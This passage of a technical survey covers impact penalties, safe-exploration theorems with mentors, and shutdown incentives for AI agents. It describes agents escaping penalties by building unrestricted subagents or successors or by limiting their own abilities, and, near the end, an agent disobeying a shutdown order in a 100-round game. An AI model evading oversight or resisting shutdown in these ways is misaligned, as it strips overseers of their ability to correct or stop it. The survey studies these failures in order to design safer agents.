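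Rollouts can greatly increase the penalty for disabling an off switch. Turner and colleagues consider an auxiliary goal that earns 1 for every step the agent is running, in a world where the agent has two steps to disable its switch. If the agent does nothing now, it can still disable the switch on the next step, so the one-step comparison gives a penalty of only 1. A rollout in which the agent stays idle ends in shutdown, and comparing with that outcome raises the penalty to 250 at their discount factor of 0.996.

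Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, found a delayed effect that rollouts don't handle properly. An agent has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. The rollout predicts the broken vase as soon as the agent opens the door, so the agent receives the penalty then. Once the agent is outside, the broken vase is the default outcome, and closing the door does not offset the earlier penalty. The agent therefore leaves the door open.

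They recommend going back to the baseline of inaction since the start, which gives the agent a reason to close the door. That baseline also brings back the incentive to return the rescued vase to the belt. To remove that incentive, they suggest rewarding the agent for as long as the vase is safe, instead of once for lifting it. In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) object that a reward large enough to prevent offsetting may also outweigh other damage in the finished state, and that many tasks have no finished state. They add that an agent that keeps receiving reward after it has finished has a new reason to avoid shutdown. Lindner et al. consider offsetting an unsolved problem.

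### Tests in small grids

In their 2019 paper, Krakovna and colleagues trained Q-learning agents with every combination of these baselines and measures, then evaluated them with a separate score that the agents couldn't observe, where 1 meant the desired behaviour and 0 the undesired one. In the sushi grid, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. In the vase grid, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline. The stepwise baseline avoided both the sushi grid failure and the vase grid failure.

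In another test grid, the agent had to push a box out of its way, either down into a corner, which was quicker, or to the right, where it could still move the box later. Both pushes made the starting state unreachable, because the agent ended up on the other side of the box. Unreachability scored 0 with every baseline, while relative reachability and attainable utility scored close to 1.

For each combination, the researchers chose the weight β that gave the best hidden score. The results therefore show what a penalty can achieve once someone has tuned it towards the right outcome. A designer who has overlooked a side effect can't tune it this way. Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is a safer way to search, but it doesn't guarantee that the first useful behaviour will be harmless.

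The experiments used five grids, each testing a different behavior: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling the agent's off switch, rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt and then putting it back, and blocking a pallet on its way to a person. The auxiliary goals were random, and the agents that used rollouts had a perfect model of their grid.

| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
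|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline with rollouts | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Same, without rollouts or a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same as first, but penalising only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Same as first, but starting-state baseline | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Same as first, but inaction baseline | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
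| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass every test if it had the same baseline and penalised gains as well as losses. Five random goals were enough to protect the crate, which supports their view that a harmful act tends to affect many goals at once, at least in a world with very few objects.

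### SafeLife

Each of these grids had a few dozen states and one possible side effect. Wainwright and Eckersley's *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) is a much harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells come alive or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. Its levels have billions of states, and small disturbances can spread. Wainwright and Eckersley thought relative reachability and attainable utility needed further research before anyone could apply them to worlds this large.

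*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) applied the attainable utility penalty to four SafeLife tasks. The agents earned reward for building grey patterns or removing red ones. The reward did not depend on the green patterns, which an agent could damage by walking past. The paper measured side effects by comparing the final green cells with those that would have existed without the agent. The penalty used a single auxiliary goal, which came from a neural network trained to compress each view of the level into one number.

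On the easiest building task, the agent's side effects were 28% of an ordinary agent's. The figure was 63% on a version with more green cells, 39% on one where new yellow cells kept appearing at random, and about 75% on the removal task. The agent earned about as much reward as the ordinary one, or more, on every task except the version with more green cells.

Turner and colleagues also tried a simple penalty for any difference from the starting state. It did better on side effects in two of the tasks where little changed by itself, but earned less reward. In the task with random new cells, agents with this penalty wandered and usually earned no reward. This fits the earlier results on the starting-state baseline.

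It remains unexplained why one auxiliary goal worked well but more than two made the results worse, when more goals had helped in the small grids. When the researchers raised the penalty's weight far enough, the agent stopped moving. The penalty shapes only what the agent eventually learns, so the agent can still do serious damage during training. Halving the average damage helps when there are many green patterns, but protecting the only copy of an archive requires something closer to a guarantee.

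### Future tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues gives these penalties a firmer theoretical basis, starting from the idea that side effects matter because people may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. After the current task, the agent might be asked to reach a randomly chosen state i. If this takes N_i(s) steps from state s, then s is worth γ^N_i(s) for that task. The agent receives an extra reward proportional to the average of these values over all possible tasks.

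On its own, this reward causes interference, because taking the sushi off the belt keeps more tasks possible. The agent should therefore get credit only for tasks that would have been possible anyway. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, since the start. Both agents now attempt the second task, and the real agent earns its credit only when both have arrived. If the reference agent is in state b, the credit is

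γ^max(N_i(s), N_i(b))

"Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks" defines an interference incentive as a case where, with no task reward, some policy earns more than the baseline policy. Its Proposition 2 shows that this can't happen in a deterministic world. The credit for future task i is γ raised to the larger of two step counts, one of which is N_i(b), the number of steps needed to complete the task from the baseline state. The credit therefore can't exceed γ^N_i(b). The agent earns that amount by following the baseline policy, so it has no reason to depart from it except to do its task. The proof covers any number of steps and any number of irreversible changes. In a deterministic world, the scheme also gives the same incentives as relative reachability with the inaction baseline.

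The result no longer holds when chance events are sampled independently in the real agent's world and the reference agent's world. Suppose someone is about to enter a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase, and the agent could lock the door. For a task that needs the vase, the reference agent succeeds 90% of the time. If the real agent leaves the door open, its vase also survives 90% of the time, so both agents succeed 81% of the time. If it locks the door, both succeed 90% of the time, so it has a reason to lock the person out. Krakovna and colleagues say that both worlds should share the same chance events, but that it is unclear how to arrange this outside a simulator.

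In the experiments, an agent with the future-task reward but no baseline took the sushi, and one with a baseline left it alone. The experiments also tested a simpler reward for being able to return to the starting state. In one grid, the agent had to collect coins, which disappeared for good, while avoiding pushing boxes into places from which it couldn't recover them. Collecting the first coin made the starting state unreachable, so the simpler reward had no further effect and the agent misplaced every box. With two boxes, the future-task agent misplaced neither. With three, the exact calculation ran out of memory, and an agent that approximated it with a neural network misplaced one box on average.

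Proposition 2 rules out one bad incentive but doesn't limit the harm an agent may do in pursuing its task. If breaking the vase increases the agent's task reward by more than it reduces its future-task reward, the agent breaks it.

### Subagents and self-imposed limits

These measures count what the agent can reach, which may differ from what people can reach. If an agent encrypted the archive with a key that only it knew, it could still restore every file, so it would receive little or no penalty even though the human would have lost access.

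Stuart Armstrong's *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* illustrates this gap with a robot that earns its reward when any robot reaches a blue button. Its penalty depends on its own ability to reach a red button. It can also assemble a second robot from nearby parts. With the plain stepwise baseline, it programs the second robot to stay idle for two turns and then do whatever best serves the blue-button goal. Building this subagent doesn't change the first robot's own ability to reach the red button, so it incurs no penalty. The first robot then does nothing forever, which is identical to the baseline, so it incurs no penalty whatever the second robot does.

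Inaction rollouts partly close this loophole, because the simulation includes what the subagent will do later. Armstrong shows that a subagent could behave well only while its maker follows the policy used in the rollout, and act without restriction afterwards. But if that policy is inaction and the maker really does nothing, the subagent can't tell the simulation from reality.

Subagents can bypass a penalty on gained ability but not one on lost ability. Suppose the agent is penalised for becoming more able to reach the red button. A subagent that ignores its orders can walk past the button, because the first robot couldn't make it press the button and so has gained no ability. This trick doesn't work against a penalty on losses. In one of Armstrong's examples, the subagent has no legs, and the first robot can make it mobile only by handing over its own, which would leave the first robot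 unable to reach the red button. Naiff and Goel (2023) summarise the result in the same way in *Low-impact agency*.

This is partly reassuring, because the penalty on losses is the one that protects the archive. But a subagent can undermine the penalty on gains, and that penalty kept the agent from disabling its off switch in Turner and colleagues' experiments.

One reply is that, with a suitable auxiliary goal, building the subagent would itself incur a penalty. Armstrong answers, in a comment on *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, that this penalty would have to exceed the penalties the agent would incur by doing the work alone. A single penalty for building a subagent could easily be smaller than the many later penalties it avoids. By contrast, *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) predicts that when resources are limited and the future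 is uncertain, a penalty that preserves flexibility will lead an agent to build only subagents that it can easily stop or redirect. This fits Armstrong's result for losses, because an agent that can give its subagent orders keeps the abilities it handed over.

An agent can also escape a penalty on gains without building anything, by limiting its own abilities. In Armstrong's example, a robot makes itself unable to turn while walking, so it can pass close to the red button without becoming more able to press it. In *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline*, Armstrong calls an agent time-inconsistent if it would accept a loss now to restrict its own later choices, and argues that the stepwise baseline produces such agents. A penalty meant to preserve options can therefore give an agent a reason to destroy some of its own. This incentive can't arise in a one-shot model,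 where there are no later choices to restrict.

### From harm per step to total harm

An agent may also do great damage through many small losses, which relative reachability handles surprisingly badly. Krakovna and colleagues give an example with two vases, each either intact or broken, so there are four possible states. Breaking the first vase makes two of the four states unreachable, and breaking the second makes only one more unreachable. With the stepwise baseline and no discounting, the penalty is 1/2 for the first vase and 1/4 for the second. With more vases, each penalty is half the previous one, so the total never reaches 1.

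Suppose β is 1 and the agent gains 0.1 for each vase it breaks. It won't break just one vase, because the penalty is 0.5. But breaking twenty gains it 2 for a total penalty of just under 1, so it breaks all twenty. A designer who checked one act at a time would wrongly conclude that the vases were safe. Krakovna and colleagues propose giving more weight to the states people care about, which could help. Attainable utility with a separate auxiliary goal for each vase would also avoid the problem, because each broken vase would add the same penalty, but the designer would have to know that the vases mattered.

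A theorem in the 2020 SafeLife paper by Turner and colleagues limits the total loss of long-run value. Suppose the agent can certainly get from one state to another, and back again, in at most k steps each way. For any reward function with values between 0 and 1, the best achievable long-run values of the two states then differ by at most

(1 − γ^k) / (1 − γ)

At γ = 0.99 and k = 10, this is about 9.6 out of a possible 100. The result holds however many steps follow. If there is no way back, the result doesn't apply and the loss can be the full 100.

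Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, prove a bound that does allow irreversible acts. In their method, several overseers score each act the agent could take. The penalty Δ is the total difference between these scores and the scores of a cautious baseline act, such as doing nothing. The agent maximises its own utility minus λΔ, and the weight λ changes after every step:

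λ′ = λ + η(ℓ − α)

Here ℓ is the harm observed, from 0 to 1, α is the rate of harm that the designer will tolerate, and η is the step size. After a harmful act, the agent becomes more cautious, and after a harmless one it relaxes a little. Let λ* be a weight at which the agent always chooses the baseline act. If λ starts at λ₀, the average harm over n steps is at most

α + C/n, where C = (λ* − λ₀)/η + 1

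The theorem holds however situations arise, even if an adversary chooses them. But multiplying its bound by n shows that it allows total harm of up to αn + C. With α = 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the agent could destroy 100 irreplaceable archives and still meet the target.

If the designer sets α to 0, however, the total harm can never exceed C. The weight then only goes up, so each loss makes the agent permanently more cautious until it chooses only the baseline act. With λ₀ = 0, λ* = 10 and η = 5, the agent can cause at most the equivalent of three full losses, however long it runs. This bounds lasting harm, but the agent may end up doing nothing useful.

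The bound depends on assumptions that are harder to meet when acts are irreversible. The baseline act has to be harmless in every state, including states that earlier mistakes led to. Someone also has to observe each loss. If a loss can go unnoticed for D steps, C grows by D, so a missing file that nobody notices for 1,000 steps could allow 1,000 further losses. Because the worst possible loss counts as 1, the first mistake may be the catastrophe. Overman and Bayati say their method is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes.

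### Wanted changes and harmful inaction

People usually deploy an agent because they want something to change, and a penalty on lost options can block good changes along with bad ones. Suppose the agent's flawed goal gives +10 for deleting the archive in every case. In the recycle bin example, the penalty for erasure is 2β/3 without discounting, so any β above 15 protects the files. This holds even if the files are clutter, because reachability doesn't depend on what a file contains. The penalty therefore prevents an expected loss of 2 without any knowledge of what humans want, but it misses the gain of 6 that would come from asking a well-informed human.

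Lindner and colleagues argue that a good measure of impact would have to distinguish harmful, neutral and beneficial effects, which requires some account of what people value, and the penalty was supposed to work without one. Naiff and Goel illustrate the difficulty with an agent whose movements slightly shift the balance of the Earth and so change the orbits of the planets over a billion years. If impact means the amount of mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would have a trivial impact compared with those changes.

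The problem gets worse as the agent's predictions improve. In a chaotic environment, almost any act eventually changes the weather. An agent that can foresee this receives a large penalty for almost everything it does, so it does nothing. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight until the agent acts, the penalty may be too small to prevent real damage.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. If an agent is driving on a winding road and stops steering, the car crashes. Krakovna and colleagues noted in 2019 that, under the stepwise baseline, the driving agent would not be penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would spill it anyway. The same would be true of much worse damage. Using a baseline of inaction since the start doesn't always help, since an agent may take over a car that is already moving. Lindner and colleagues suggest replacing inaction with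 a policy that experts know to be safe, such as following the road, but someone has to supply that policy for each kind of task.

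## Asking a mentor before unfamiliar acts

When doing nothing is dangerous, an agent needs a safe policy to fall back on. Experts may be able to follow such a policy even if they can't write it down. The agent can use their skill by asking a mentor, a trusted person or program that shows what it would do in the agent's situation. The mentor doesn't have to list dangerous acts or define harm. Researchers developed this approach for agents that can make irreparable mistakes, so its theorems cover irreversible acts.

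### Heaven or Hell

Plaut and colleagues use a problem they call "Heaven or Hell" to show why an agent may need help. The agent must choose between two acts, one leading to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every later step and the other to a state that gives 0 forever, and it can't tell in advance which is which. If it chooses the first act with probability p and there are T steps, its expected loss is about (1 − p)T when the first act is the good one and about pT when the second is. One of these losses is at least about T/2, so every learner loses about half the available reward, or more, in one of the two cases.

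*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses a similar pair of worlds to show that no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret when there may be traps. Regret is sublinear if it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, so that the average loss per step approaches zero. An agent with a prior can still make a sensible bet, such as when it thinks the archive is 60% likely to be clutter, but it can't find out whether the bet was good until it has deleted the files.

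Some regret bounds rule this problem out by assuming recovery or resets. Others avoid it through their definition of regret. One definition starts the agent and a reference policy in the same state, runs them separately, and compares their total rewards. Another measures how much better the reference policy would do from each situation the agent has reached.

Suppose the reference policy goes to Heaven, the agent goes to Hell, and the run lasts 1,000 steps. The agent's regret is 999 when measured against the reference policy's separate run, but at most 1 when measured from the agent's own history, because nothing it could do after the first step would earn more. By the second definition, an agent that destroys an irreplaceable archive and then works flawlessly also has almost no regret. Kosoy notes that algorithms with sublinear regret of this kind eventually enter every trap they encounter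 if they work in enough different worlds.

### The limits of exploration

Even a weaker aim than sublinear regret can be dangerous. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies agents that only have to do well eventually. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment a computer could simulate, its policy's value approaches the best value available from wherever it has ended up, a standard that an agent in a trap meets easily.

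The theorem assumes that no course of action in the true environment gives nearly the highest possible reward forever. Then, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes permanently inaccessible to the agent. For example, the agent is eventually either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. Likewise, it eventually deletes the archive unless it loses the ability to.

The proof first shows that the agent keeps trying every course of action for as long as the opportunity recurs. Suppose it tried some course of action five times and never again. Another computable environment would have looked exactly the same so far, but a sixth attempt there would bring the highest reward forever. The agent would be far from optimal in that environment, which contradicts the definition. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of causing the event, the chance that the event hasn't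 happened after 1,000 attempts is at most about 0.004%.

One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether a person could fly by jumping from high enough, and was bothered by never being able to find out. The theorem shows that an agent can stay safe only by leaving some such questions unanswered.

An agent that maximises expected reward under its own beliefs leaves some questions about its environment open. In an example from the paper, one act always pays 0.5. A second act either pays nothing forever or starts to pay 1 from some unknown date, and the discount factor is 0.9. Trying the second act at the start is worthwhile. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the chance that it will ever pay is below 1%. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.46, so the agent stops trying, although it may be wrong.

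Whether such an agent avoids traps depends on its prior. More pessimism protects it better but can keep it from learning. *Evolving Robustness--Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (2026) describes an agent that judges each act by the pessimistic end of its range of beliefs. If the safe act gives it no new information, its beliefs never change and it may reject a better act forever, in which case its regret grows linearly in T.

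A mentor can provide the missing information without the agent having to experiment. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which leaves all exploration to a mentor and asks the mentor to explore more when it expects to learn more. In a small test world with irreversible changes, Mentee did better than both the asymptotically optimal agents and its rather weak mentor.

### Learning from similar states

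Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, began with an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe, meaning any irreparable harm. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of the payoffs is the chance of avoiding it in every round. A low average risk isn't enough, because a 1% risk in each of 10,000 rounds leaves about a 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ chance of avoiding catastrophe. They therefore require the agent's total risk, beyond what the mentor would have taken, to approach zero as the number of rounds grows.

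"Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help" proves that, in the worst case, an agent that asks its mentor for help in a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor could always avoid one. To ask this rarely and still avoid catastrophe, the agent also needs to know that the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn.

The 2025 paper on irreversible dynamics extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward. The agent moves through an infinite set of states, which it describes by n numbers, and may never see the same state twice. At each step:

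1. It observes the state and uses an ordinary learning algorithm to predict what the mentor would do.
2. It looks for a similar earlier state in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same act.
3. If there is no such state within a distance ε, it asks the mentor and copies the answer.
4. Otherwise it takes the predicted act.

The agent also asks the mentor at a few randomly chosen steps, to train the prediction algorithm. It never observes its reward, and the mentor's policy doesn't have to be optimal.

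The method relies on an assumption called local generalization. In the version for avoiding catastrophe, it states that

|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · ‖s − s′‖

Here π(s) is the mentor's act in state s, μ(s, a) is the chance that act a avoids catastrophe in s, ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between two states, and L is a constant. Suppose L is 2 and two archives are 0.01 apart. If the agent treats the second archive as the mentor treated the first, it raises the risk of catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

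The agent compares each state only with states in which the mentor answered, not with its own later acts. This prevents it from drifting from the mentor's advice through a long series of small steps, each similar to the one before. Some impact penalties don't protect against many small losses in this way.

### The three reductions

Plaut and colleagues prove their theorem in three steps, which turn an algorithm for an easy problem into one for a hard problem. In the easy problem, the agent predicts the mentor's acts, learns the right answer after every prediction, and can do no lasting harm. It makes only about c mistakes, where c grows with the logarithm of T and with the complexity of the class of possible mentor policies.

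- **Occasional answers.** If the agent learns the right answer in only k randomly chosen steps out of T, it makes at most about (T/k)c mistakes.
- **Irreparable mistakes.** The agent acts alone only near a state where the mentor took the same act, so each remaining mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. The total extra risk is at most about Lε(T/k)c.
- **Reward.** Applied to the way acts change the state, the same bound keeps the agent's path close to the mentor's in probability. Leaving that path can cost at most T steps of reward, so the regret is at most about T times the extra risk.

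A smaller ε makes the agent safer, but it then has to ask more questions to cover the space of possible states, of order ε⁻ⁿ. Plaut and colleagues choose

ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

With these values, the extra risk is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring the factors c and L. The regret and the number of questions are both of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). Because this exponent is below 1, the agent's average reward is at least the mentor's in the limit, and the agent asks in a shrinking share of steps. The theorem measures regret against the mentor's separate run, so if the agent enters a trap, its regret includes all the reward it loses there until step T.

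This is a strong result about what is possible, but the exponent is close to 1 unless n is small. For a million steps, ignoring constants, the bound is about 32,000 at n = 1, 100,000 at n = 2 and 530,000 at n = 10. At n = 10, the agent may have to ask in more than half of its steps, and the bound falls to 10% of steps only when the run lasts about 10²² steps.

The regret bound also contains the factor c. If c is just the natural logarithm of T and every other constant is 1, the bound at n = 10 exceeds the largest possible regret until T is about 10⁴⁴. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely sublinear for large n. They suggest giving the agent earlier demonstrations at the start so it doesn't have to cover the whole space by asking.

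### Doing better than the mentor

Plaut and colleagues' agent learns only to copy its mentor. In Kosoy's delegative reinforcement learning, the agent can approach the best possible policy even if its mentor, called an advisor, seldom chooses the best act. The advisor must never take an act that destroys long-run value, and in every state it must take an optimal act with a probability above some ε.

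The agent starts with N hypotheses, each describing how the world works and how the advisor behaves. It repeatedly picks a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and follows the best policy under it for a while. Before each act, it checks whether every hypothesis it still considers plausible gives the advisor some chance of taking that act. If so, the act can't lead into a trap, and the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent lets the advisor act and learns from what it sees.

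Suppose the archive is either clutter, which the advisor deletes half the time, or irreplaceable, in which case the advisor never deletes it. The agent can't rule out that the archive is irreplaceable, so it delegates the decision to the advisor. If the advisor refuses to delete the archive five times in a row, the probability that it is clutter falls from 60% to about 4%.

Kosoy measures regret against the best policy from the start and divides it by the length of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so that it lies between 0 and 1. This regret is at most of order (1 − γ)^(1/4), and the agent usually delegates about (1 − γ)^(−1/4) times. For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these figures are 0.1 and 10. The full bounds also include a factor of N^(3/2), which is about 32 for ten hypotheses and 1,000 for a hundred. With ten hypotheses and all other factors set to 1, the regret bound is below 1, the maximum possible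 regret, only when the horizon exceeds about a million steps.

The proof assumes that there are finitely many states, acts and hypotheses, and that one of the hypotheses is true. Under these assumptions, an agent can learn the best policy without entering a trap, except for a small chance that it discards the true hypothesis.

### Respecting precedent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) allows what happens next to depend on the entire history. The agent has a prior over a countable set of world models that includes the true one. At each step, it takes the most probable models until their total probability reaches a threshold β, say 99%. It then chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across these models.

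To decide whether to ask, the agent samples a model of the world and a model of the mentor from its beliefs. It lets the mentor act if, in these models, the mentor would earn more than the agent's own worst-case value by a partly random margin. It also lets the mentor act if every plan has a worst-case value of zero. In the long run, the agent performs at least as well as the mentor would from the same history, and the chance of asking approaches zero.

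Its safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as the deletion of the last copy of a file. For each such event, the prior includes a model that matches the true world exactly until E happens and then pays nothing forever. No evidence can count against this model before E happens, so it keeps a constant share c_E of the true model's probability. If β is high enough, the agent always takes this model into account and gives any act that causes E a worst-case value of zero. It then chooses something else or lets the mentor act. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

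1 − (1 − β)/(c_E · w)

where w is the prior probability of the true model. If w is 0.01 and c_E is 0.001, a 99% guarantee requires 1 − β to be one in ten million. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor act alone at first, which would raise the probability of the true model before the agent takes over.

Nobody has to tell the agent which events to avoid, and the theorem holds however long the agent runs. But the theorem no longer applies to an event once the mentor has caused it. If the mentor deletes the last copy of a worthless file, the theorem no longer rules out the agent deleting last copies. It may still rule out deleting the last copy of an irreplaceable file, but only if the agent's models can recognise that narrower event.

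### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses a simpler form of pessimism. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also allows a very bad reward of −L. After a long run of good rewards, the agent has little to gain from trying anything new and a great deal to lose. If an act has probability p of bringing −L forever, its value is at most 1 − (L + 1)p. With L = 999, a probability of 0.2% makes the value at most −1.

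The agent has one or more mentors, and at each step t it follows this procedure:

1. If it expects a value of −1 or less even from its best plan, a mentor takes that step.
2. With probability t^(−1/3), a randomly chosen mentor takes over for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps, so that the agent can learn from it.
3. Otherwise, the agent does whatever maximises expected reward under its beliefs.

The mentors' share of the steps approaches zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, a random mentor takeover around the millionth step lasts about 230 steps and has a 1% chance of starting at each step the agent controls, so mentors are in charge about 70% of the time. Their share falls to about 26% around the billionth step and 4% around the trillionth. The expected number of times the agent hands over for safety is also limited, however long it runs. For L = 999 and a true world with prior probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the limit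 is about 7 million steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's regret against its best mentor is of order T^(2/3+ε) for any small ε > 0. More precisely, the result limits the number of steps from which some mentor would do noticeably better than the agent. Cohen and Hutter's theorem gives no such rate.

The safety theorem depends on how simple an event is to recognise. Let K(E) be the length in bits of the shortest program that can tell from the agent's history whether E has just happened. If

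L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C)

for a certain constant C, the agent never causes E before one of its mentors does. A larger L also gives some protection after a mentor has set a precedent. If L is 1,000 times this minimum, the agent can't cause any of the first 36 occurrences.

This theorem involves no chance of failure, but each extra bit in the description of an event doubles the L needed to prevent it. If K(E) + C is 30 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text, L has to be about a billion. With an L of this size, one term in the performance bound, 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3), exceeds T, the largest possible shortfall under this measure, until T passes 10⁵⁶. The agent may do much better than the bound, but the two theorems together don't show that it can be both useful and safe from complicated harms over a realistic number of steps.

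### What the guarantees count

| Result | Worlds covered | Compared with | Starting point | Limit on dangerous acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plaut and colleagues | Infinitely many states, with a known measure of similarity | Mentor | Start of the run | Total extra risk approaches zero |
| Kosoy | Finite, with finitely many hypotheses | Best policy | Start of the run | Agent delegates unless the act is safe under every plausible hypothesis |
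| Cohen and Hutter | Any in a countable set of models | Mentor | Agent's present history | Probably never causes a new event of a given complexity |
| Ebtekar and Cohen | Any computable | Best mentor | Agent's present history | Never causes a simple event before a mentor does |

An agent that deleted an irreplaceable archive on its first day could still satisfy the performance theorems in the last two rows, because no mentor could bring the archive back either. Only the safety theorems in those rows protect against traps, and they cover particular events and do not account for how much value is lost. Cohen and Hutter measure performance this way because a regret bound from the start is impossible in such general worlds.

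Comparing the agent with a separate run is stricter, but it gives little weight to traps near the end. If the run lasts a million steps, an agent that falls into a trap in the last 10,000 loses at most 1% of the total reward, although the trap may do harm for years afterwards. Plaut and colleagues' limit on total extra risk avoids this problem because it counts a catastrophe the same at every step.

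### What the mentor has to provide

Cohen and colleagues argue that in complicated environments, a mentor, who only has to act, has an advantage over the human in an off-switch game, who has to judge a proposal. Because a long and dangerous sequence of acts is unfamiliar, people may never carry it out, even if they wouldn't recognise the danger when someone proposed it. A mentor can therefore keep an agent away from harms that an overseer with a veto would fail to prevent.

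Asking a mentor helps most while the agent stays in situations that the mentor could have reached alone. Ebtekar and Cohen point out that each mentor has to deal with the consequences of what others have done. A pilot who never enters a spin is a good mentor for avoiding spins, but may not know how to get out of one that the agent has started.

All of these theorems treat the mentor's acts as the standard of safety. If a mentor wrongly deletes 5% of irreplaceable archives, an agent that does the same has no regret by Plaut and colleagues' measure. Kosoy's agent could do worse than its advisor after a single mistake. If it sees the advisor delete an archive, it gives zero probability to every hypothesis under which the advisor never would. When the archive was in fact irreplaceable, the hypothesis it has just ruled out is the true one, and it may go on to delete similar archives without asking.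 (The Bayesian methods all assume that the prior includes the truth, which raises further problems.)

The mentor also has to answer in time. In each of these models, as in Nayebi's game, the mentor answers within the same step, so the theorems don't cover harm that continues while the agent waits, such as a chemical leak.

Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, notes that mentors can be costly or impractical at scale and studies an agent that abstains from unfamiliar choices instead of asking. The agent achieves sublinear expected regret when each new input comes independently from the same distribution. This result is for a stateless repeated setting where abstaining is safe, which it isn't for an agent controlling a moving car.

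A mentor who is safe but unhelpful can leave the agent useless. If the mentor always stands still, Plaut and colleagues' agent incurs no regret by doing the same. Kosoy rules this out by requiring the advisor to take the optimal act with a probability above ε, and the regret bound grows as ε shrinks. Cohen and Hutter's agent can sometimes improve on a mediocre mentor. In their example, the mentor flips a coin between an act with reward 1 and one with reward 0.5, and the agent learns to choose the better act more than half the time. But the mentor had already shown the agent both acts, and neither was harmful.

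Finally, the agent has to recognise what is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues assume that it can measure perfectly how similar two states are, and they compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. In their example, two spots on an X-ray are 3 mm and 3.1 mm wide. If the risk of cancer rises sharply at 3 mm, a good measure of similarity has to treat them as very different. Similarly, two archives may have almost identical file names while only one holds irreplaceable records. An agent that compares names would find nothing unfamiliar and delete both.

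Ebtekar and Cohen's agent doesn't need a measure of distance, but its prior ranges over all computable worlds, so no computer can run it exactly. It avoids bad novelties, but also good ones, such as results that would take more skill than any mentor has.

Creating a successor that lacks the agent's restrictions is harder to prevent. If no mentor ever starts another program, a short test can detect the first time the agent starts one, and the safety theorem applies. But if mentors start programs every day, only a much longer test could tell a dangerous successor from ordinary software, and preventing its creation would take a far larger L. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that a mentor who later takes over from the original agent may be unable to stop the successor.

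## Does a future to lose turn agents against shutdown?

An agent that is good at avoiding traps may have a reason to avoid shutdown, because permanent shutdown would prevent it from achieving anything more. The one-shot off-switch game leaves out this problem, since its agent has no continuation value to lose.

### The 100-round game

In an example game of 100 rounds with no discounting, an agent has two possible acts, A and B. Each time the agent performs one, A is worth −1 to the human and B is worth +1. The agent doesn't know these values and initially considers each act equally likely to be worth +1 or −1, independently of the other. In every round it can perform an act, propose one, do nothing, or shut itself down permanently. The human answers a proposal with "go ahead" or "shut down", and the agent then chooses whether to obey.

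Suppose the agent proposes A, and the human, judging only that act, replies "shut down". In a one-round game, the agent would gain nothing by disobeying. With 99 rounds left, it does better to skip the current round and propose B in the next. If the human approves, B yields 99 over the rest of the game, and if they refuse, the agent loses nothing by having asked. Staying on has an expected value of 49.5 and shutdown has a value of 0, so the optimal agent disobeys.

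The agent correctly concludes that A is bad and never performs it, and because it shares the human's payoff, the human also gains from its disobedience. At the start of the game, an agent that always obeys has an expected payoff of 50, compared with 74.75 for one that reads "shut down" as "not that act". But people who need to stop a faulty agent can't rely on one that takes a shutdown order as rejecting only its latest proposal.

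A veto over single acts helps here too, because it gives the human a third reply, "wait", which rejects the act but leaves the agent running. The human can now say "wait" if A is bad but B is good, and "shut down" only if both are bad. A shutdown order then means the agent has nothing useful left to do, so the agent has no reason to disobey. An obedient agent now expects 74.75 as well.

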